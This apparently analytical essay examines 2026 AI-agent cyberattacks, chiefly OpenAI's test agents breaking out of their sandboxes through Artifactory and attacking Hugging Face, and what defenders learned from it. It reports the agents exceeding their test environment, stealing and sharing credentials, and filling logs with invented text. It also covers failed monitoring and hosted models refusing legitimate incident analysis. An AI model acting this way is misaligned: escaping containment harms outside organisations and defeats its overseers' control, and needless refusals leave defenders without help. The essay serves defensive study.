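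Even obvious attacks can go unnoticed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had detected the activity. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and that outside researchers made this public only in September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems two months before attacking Hugging Face, though it said they had carried out only "benign tasks".

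The dates of disclosures can therefore be misleading. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, and found incidents going back to April. The cluster of announcements that summer partly reflects when developers started looking, so it is poor evidence that their models suddenly became more dangerous in July.

Victims and investigators also differ in their willingness to discuss attacks. The Mexican agencies had reason to deny a breach, and the organisation that JADEPUFFER attacked has not been named. Security companies gain publicity from reporting an unusual case, especially if they can call it the first of its kind. Neither side has much reason to report a routine attack in which AI contributed a little, or one in which an agent tried and failed.

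Investigators can mistake a person's attack for an AI agent's, or the reverse. If a person has a chatbot write a program and then runs it by hand, the code may contain the same helpful notes that Sysdig found. If an attacker removes those notes and slows the agent down, its work may look like a person's. Now that AI attacks are in the news, investigators are probably also more likely to look for signs of them, which would raise the number of reported AI attacks even if nothing else changed.

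Each developer can examine only the use of its own models. In Mexico, the attacker used both Claude and GPT models, so Anthropic could see only what Claude did and OpenAI only what the GPT models did. Nobody has comparable records for a model that an attacker downloads and runs privately. Claude's prominence in the public record may therefore reflect Anthropic's monitoring and disclosures as much as attackers' preferences.

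### Using 12,000 recorded attempts to design a benchmark

Even a biased record can help testers decide what to test. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues used one to build a benchmark, which they describe in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025). They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had collected from over 20 countries. They combined these with other attack records and chose seven typical attack patterns, covering different methods, targets and motives.

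They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. Suppose an attack has seven stages and takes 100 hours, with 70 hours on one stage and 5 on each of the others. A model that halves the longest stage saves the attacker 35 hours, while one that fully automates a shorter stage saves only 5. The first ability matters more to defenders, though a high score on a test of the second might look more impressive.

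Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking how AI changes the cost of a representative basket of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. They wrote 50 new challenges covering different stages of an attack, including avoiding detection and keeping access after a break-in, which they thought existing tests had neglected.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once, but only 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 16% of its 1,270 attempts. The researchers concluded that the model could not carry out a complete attack, though the best models now can. They also concluded that AI was mainly giving attackers speed and scale, which closely matches what the British agency reported 20 months later.

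The method addresses a weakness of each kind of evidence. The record of attacks shows which skills attackers need, and the benchmark measures those skills under fixed conditions, with failures included. Researchers could update the basket with the cases from 2026. The Monterrey intrusion, for example, suggests testing whether a model can recognise an important machine that nobody has told it about.

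But the biases in the record carry over into the benchmark. Rodriguez and colleagues relied partly on the activity of known hacking groups to judge which attacks were likely, but the attackers in Mexico and behind JADEPUFFER were unknown. Records of past attempts also reflect what people thought to ask of older models. A benchmark based on them could easily leave out an ability nobody had yet tried to use, such as hundreds of agents using a message board to share what they find.

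## What can defenders learn from an intrusion that a score cannot tell them?

A test result can be an early sign that attackers will soon have better tools. The company then has to decide which weaknesses to fix first, which alerts need an immediate response and how to investigate an attack. A detailed account of a real intrusion helps more with those decisions. The table compares what a security team can learn from tests such as ExploitGym and AISI's ranges with what it can learn from the accounts of the Hugging Face case.

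| What the team wants to know | Tests | The Hugging Face accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model is most capable? | A ranking under equal conditions | Little, because two models shared the work |
| How often does an attack succeed? | A rate, such as 12 of 12 runs | No usable rate |
| What does an attack cost? | A median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | No figure |
| Which defences failed? | Only those the testers included | Isolation, account permissions and the handling of alerts |
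| What warning signs appeared? | Few, because usually no security team is watching | Weak alerts from several monitoring tools |
| What did the response take? | Nothing to report | New credentials and a rebuild of about a third of the infrastructure |

### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real warning signs from the daily noise of its monitoring tools. In its first notice, the company credited this system with raising the alarm by connecting signals that meant little separately.

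In the company's later timeline, according to noze, several monitoring tools picked up parts of the attack, but the alerts kept too low a severity rating, so staff lacked a full picture during it. This and the earlier account can both be true if the AI system made the connection late. The case is good evidence that AI sorting can catch an attack like this one, but it does little to show that the sorting is fast enough, since almost 58 hours passed between the first theft of data and the agents' last recovered action.

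The agents' failures made the attack harder to follow. Forlini reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions achieved nothing. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes extracts from the timeline in which the company explains that the noise from thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path.

Connecting weak alerts helps because their likelihood ratios multiply when the alerts are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine in 10,000 has an intruder on it, and that each of five kinds of alert is 10 times as likely on such a machine as on a clean one. After one alert, the chance of an intruder is still only about 0.1%, too low to justify waking anyone. After all five on the same machine, the odds are 10⁵/10⁴, or 10 to 1, a chance of about 91%. The calculation fails if the alerts share a cause, such as a faulty software update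 that sets off all five.

Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, a post for Kudelski Security, sees the noise as helping defenders, because such a loud attacker should be easy to detect. The noise does help defenders notice that something is wrong, but the more of it there is, the harder it is to work out what the attacker has achieved.

The timeline in OpenAI's report shows how quickly defenders would have had to react. Early on Saturday 11 July, the agents posted the first stolen credentials to their message board 26 minutes after taking them, but they did not run their own command on a Hugging Face machine for another 11 hours. Defenders who reacted within minutes might have cancelled the credentials before other agents had them, and even those who took all morning could have stepped in before that first command.

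Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that urgent ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack's weekend timing in July was probably a coincidence, since it followed from OpenAI restarting its tests on the Tuesday, but a human attacker could choose a weekend.

### When the hosted models refused to help

An analyst would need about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read all 17,600 actions at two minutes each. Hugging Face gave the job to AI models instead, starting with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which run on their provider's systems. Those models refused much of the work. According to noze, the filters treated taking an attack program apart the same as launching one.

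The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company. Because the agents had disguised much of what they sent out, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets. The team found the rest once it had worked out the disguise. Stopping at the simple search could have left the attackers with working passwords.

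Hugging Face says the models let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of an expert panel in July, reports a smaller saving, with timelines rebuilt in about a day instead of three or four. Nobody repeated the analysis by hand, so both figures are estimates. AI analysis also needs checking, as METR found when the model reading its transcripts overlooked some data and invented differences.

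A defender who chose a model by its hacking score would probably not have picked GLM, because its previous version, GLM-5.1, scored far below the leading models on ExploitGym. But in July, GLM was more useful than a stronger model that refused to do the work. Defenders were likely to discover this only by trying to analyse a real attack.

Complaints in June, described in The Context (2026), had given some warning. They were that Fable's filters reacted to harmless requests, such as one to "write secure code", and switched the user to a weaker model. Attackers can also cause refusals deliberately. In the Hades campaign, which Hamiel mentions, attackers planted text meant to make AI analysis tools refuse to continue. Cisco Talos points out that each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand when delay is most harmful.

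The security chief Diana Kelley complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading developer offered responders a verified way around the filters. That may be too strong, since OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for security defenders. But a company that applies during an attack may get access too late.

Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It does not conclude that developers should drop their filters. Running a model in-house doesn't require weaker filters for everyone else, and it still works if a provider is slow or unavailable. But it takes suitable hardware and people who know how to use it, which a small company may not have.

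### Cleaning up after the agents

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* explains that the agents had scattered harmless benchmark code around the network, and that this code closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. When responders couldn't tell whether they had found benchmark code or a rootkit, they rebuilt the machine.

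The logs also contained thousands of lines of invented, incoherent text. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, advises teams to expect a lot of such text and to rebuild from trusted copies instead of reconstructing an attack path that may be partly invented. Rebuilding takes more work if the machines turn out to be clean, but the team doesn't have to be right about every suspicious file.

### Why OpenAI's alerts did not stop the attack

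OpenAI received two serious alerts before its agents reached Hugging Face, and staff investigated both. After the first, on 27 June, they let the run continue. After the second, on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had taken over Artifactory. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed two days later.

A more sensitive detector would probably have changed little, because people already had the evidence and underestimated it. Hugging Face made a similar mistake with its low severity ratings. Chris Krebs told Axios that boards should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. OpenAI had spotted its agents in June and could have stopped the run, so a company also needs to settle who decides whether to stop a run and on what evidence.

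OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. In June, a run could continue because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If the teams it pages can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity.

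OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying that attack, so catching an unfamiliar attack would be better evidence that it works.

OpenAI also concluded that defences must be independent of one another. All its sandboxes had relied on Artifactory, so breaking that one service was enough to get around the isolation of every sandbox.

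Suppose that three defences each fail against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that all three rely on one shared service, and that attackers can break this service 2% of the time. The chance that everything fails is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

or about 20 times as high. A fourth defence that relied on the same service would barely reduce it. These figures are invented, but they show why counting defences can be misleading.

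OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. It is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems, because a change to one system can accidentally open a gap in another. A company can test its own isolation the same way, before an incident exposes a gap.

### What other organisations did with the accounts

After repairing the Artifactory flaws, JFrog protected its cloud customers directly and told those who run their own copies to upgrade. The Dutch national cyber security centre then issued a notice about the repairs, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (NCSC, 2026), which links to OpenAI's account of the incident. The repairs are probably the clearest benefit to other companies, because each could remove a specific weakness whether or not it cared about AI.

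The security company Elastic matched its detection rules to each stage of the attack. It recommends watching for outcomes, such as a data-processing program that starts running unexpected commands, or a stolen credential being used from an unfamiliar place. The agents' tools and addresses changed constantly, so a list of known bad addresses would soon have gone out of date.

Elastic sells these rules and says they don't cover everything the agents tried. It also replayed the attack using public information and made-up data. The replay shows how Elastic's product would display such an attack, but not whether it would have caught the real one in time.

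HiddenLayer published a technical companion to Hugging Face's timeline, based on more than 500 items that the agents had left in public, so outsiders could study some of the attackers' own material as well as the victim's account.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written with SANS and released on 27 July, gives the broadest set of recommendations, with a checklist for the first week, month and quarter. Hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it. Lee, one of its authors, singles out decoys, such as fake passwords and fake systems. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so a single use is a strong warning sign, whereas most of the agents' probes looked too minor to report. In another case, Sysdig probably caught the JADEPUFFER ransomware with a decoy, which is some evidence that decoys work on AI agents.

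On the SANS panel, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to choose their one to three most important systems, strengthen the boundaries around them, and then place decoys there. This is more realistic for a small team than trying to fix everything at once.

### Are the lessons new?

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are "older than the headline". It advises companies to isolate anything that runs code, test their investigation tools and control the credentials that programs use. Hugging Face's own report supports much of this. The company calls the individual weaknesses familiar and says a capable human could have found them. One of the most damaging was a shared account that had far too much access because of a setup error.

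The table separates the older advice from the parts that depend on AI.

| Lesson | Standard advice before July? | What AI changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit what each account can reach | Yes | Agents can try many more routes, so they are more likely to find a mistake |
| Replace exposed credentials quickly | Yes | Hundreds of agents can share a credential within minutes |
| Connect alerts from different systems | Yes | Thousands of failures surround the few actions that matter |
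| Keep a tested model on your own machines | No | Hosted models may refuse to analyse an attack |
| Expect invented evidence | Mostly no | Agents can leave large amounts of meaningless text and misleading code |
| Treat an AI test as a possible source of attacks | Mostly no | The program under test may attack the systems around it |

AI agents can make old security advice more urgent. Suppose a network has a serious mistake in one of 500 places, and a human intruder has time to check 50 of them. The intruder has a 10% chance of finding the mistake, while a group of agents that checks all 500 will find it. Hugging Face similarly writes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

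The Internet Storm Center is mostly right about what companies should do, but its argument is less helpful on how soon they should do it. Its advice to test investigation tools also addresses a new danger, that a commercial AI model will refuse to read the evidence.

Hamiel's warning against overreaction also has some merit. Writing on 23 July, before either company had published its full account, he objected that nobody knew what the attack had cost. Cost matters because few attackers would spend a million dollars to steal something worth ten thousand. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on the Zero Energy range has since weakened this objection. A range isn't a real company, and the figure leaves out the cost of obtaining a model without safeguards, but it is now hard to assume that only rich attackers can afford such attacks.

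Ciaran Martin, another member of the SANS panel, was more worried about policy made in a panic, based on circumstances that should rarely recur. That is a good reason to start with measures that would be worthwhile anyway. Limiting an account's access also helps against a human thief, so a company can do it before settling how dangerous AI is.

### The risk of preparing for the last attack

The July agents left obvious traces because nobody had told them to avoid detection. They repeated actions that had already worked, followed skilled actions with meaningless commands and left encryption keys behind. Elastic lists such habits as signs of an AI attacker, but advises against blocking activity based on those signs alone. A detector that relied on them might miss a better-organised agent. The post-mortem also acknowledges that its observations may not hold for later models or for agents directed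 by skilled people.

According to iTnews, the post-mortem advises teams to dismiss malformed commands as routine noise from agents. That saves time against a clumsy attacker, but it could become especially bad advice if attackers grow more careful and hide useful commands among broken ones.

Publishing the details may change the next attack. Joshua Wright, also on the SANS panel, expects accounts of the incident to end up in the training data of future models. He thinks decoys will stay useful longer than lists of known patterns, because decoys respond to what an intruder does. Lee suggests rehearsing against an AI attacker told to stay quiet.

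Some important precautions hardly feature in the July accounts because the agents had no reason to do the damage those precautions guard against. The agents destroyed very little, so defenders can learn almost nothing about backups from the case. The victim of JADEPUFFER, however, lost data permanently, and Fortune (2026) notes that trained AI models are attractive ransomware targets because they are expensive to make and may have no backup copies. A company that copied only Hugging Face's improvements could still lose all its data to a cruder attacker.

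The July repairs did not keep Artifactory safe for long. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) describes another flaw, which attackers were reportedly using, that affects every release in the July series before 7.161.20. That includes 7.161.15, the version Willison had linked to for the July repairs. Nothing published connects the two sets of flaws, but a company that installed the July repairs and then stopped updating would still have been exposed.

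Mogull may also have overestimated how much time defenders had. He placed July at the second of four stages, before attackers deliberately direct such models and the ability spreads widely, and called the remaining time a planning window. Attackers had already directed weaker models in the GTG-1002 and Mexican campaigns. By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a marked rise in attacks that used AI agents.

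### Decisions that also need trend data

It is hard to judge from one intrusion how fast a company should install updates. The July agents used unknown flaws at some points, and installing every update within an hour would not have helped there. But when agents broke into OpenAI's own research environment on 19 July, they used a flaw that was already public, so a prompt update might have stopped them. JADEPUFFER used flaws up to five years old. To set a deadline, a company needs to know how soon attackers usually start using a flaw after it becomes public. For example, the Canadian notice lists the later Artifactory flaw as affecting the software from 28 August, and the US cybersecurity agency added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September. A company that updates once a month could easily have been too late.

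Paging somebody at weekends costs little, so a single weekend attack is enough to justify it. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time people (168 hours a week divided by 40), before holidays and illness. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many urgent alerts arrive each month, how many are real and how much damage a short delay would do. A company's own records and national figures can help with those estimates, and the July case is one example of the damage that can follow a delay.

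Budgets need the same information. Suppose a measure costs $100,000 a year and halves the chance of a breach that would cost $5 million. If the yearly chance of a breach is p, the measure saves an average of

0.5 × p × $5 million = $2.5 million × p.

Suppose a security measure costs $100,000 a year and would reduce the loss from a breach by $2.5 million. It pays for itself if the chance of a breach is above 4% a year. At 1% it saves an average of only $25,000 a year, and at 10% it saves $250,000. An incident report can help a company estimate the cost of a breach and identify which measures would have limited it, but estimating the chance of a breach requires data from many companies over time.

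The estimate also needs regular updates. In February, AISI estimated from its tests that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. A company that sets its security budget once a year based on last summer's attack could be planning for a much weaker attacker than the one it will face.
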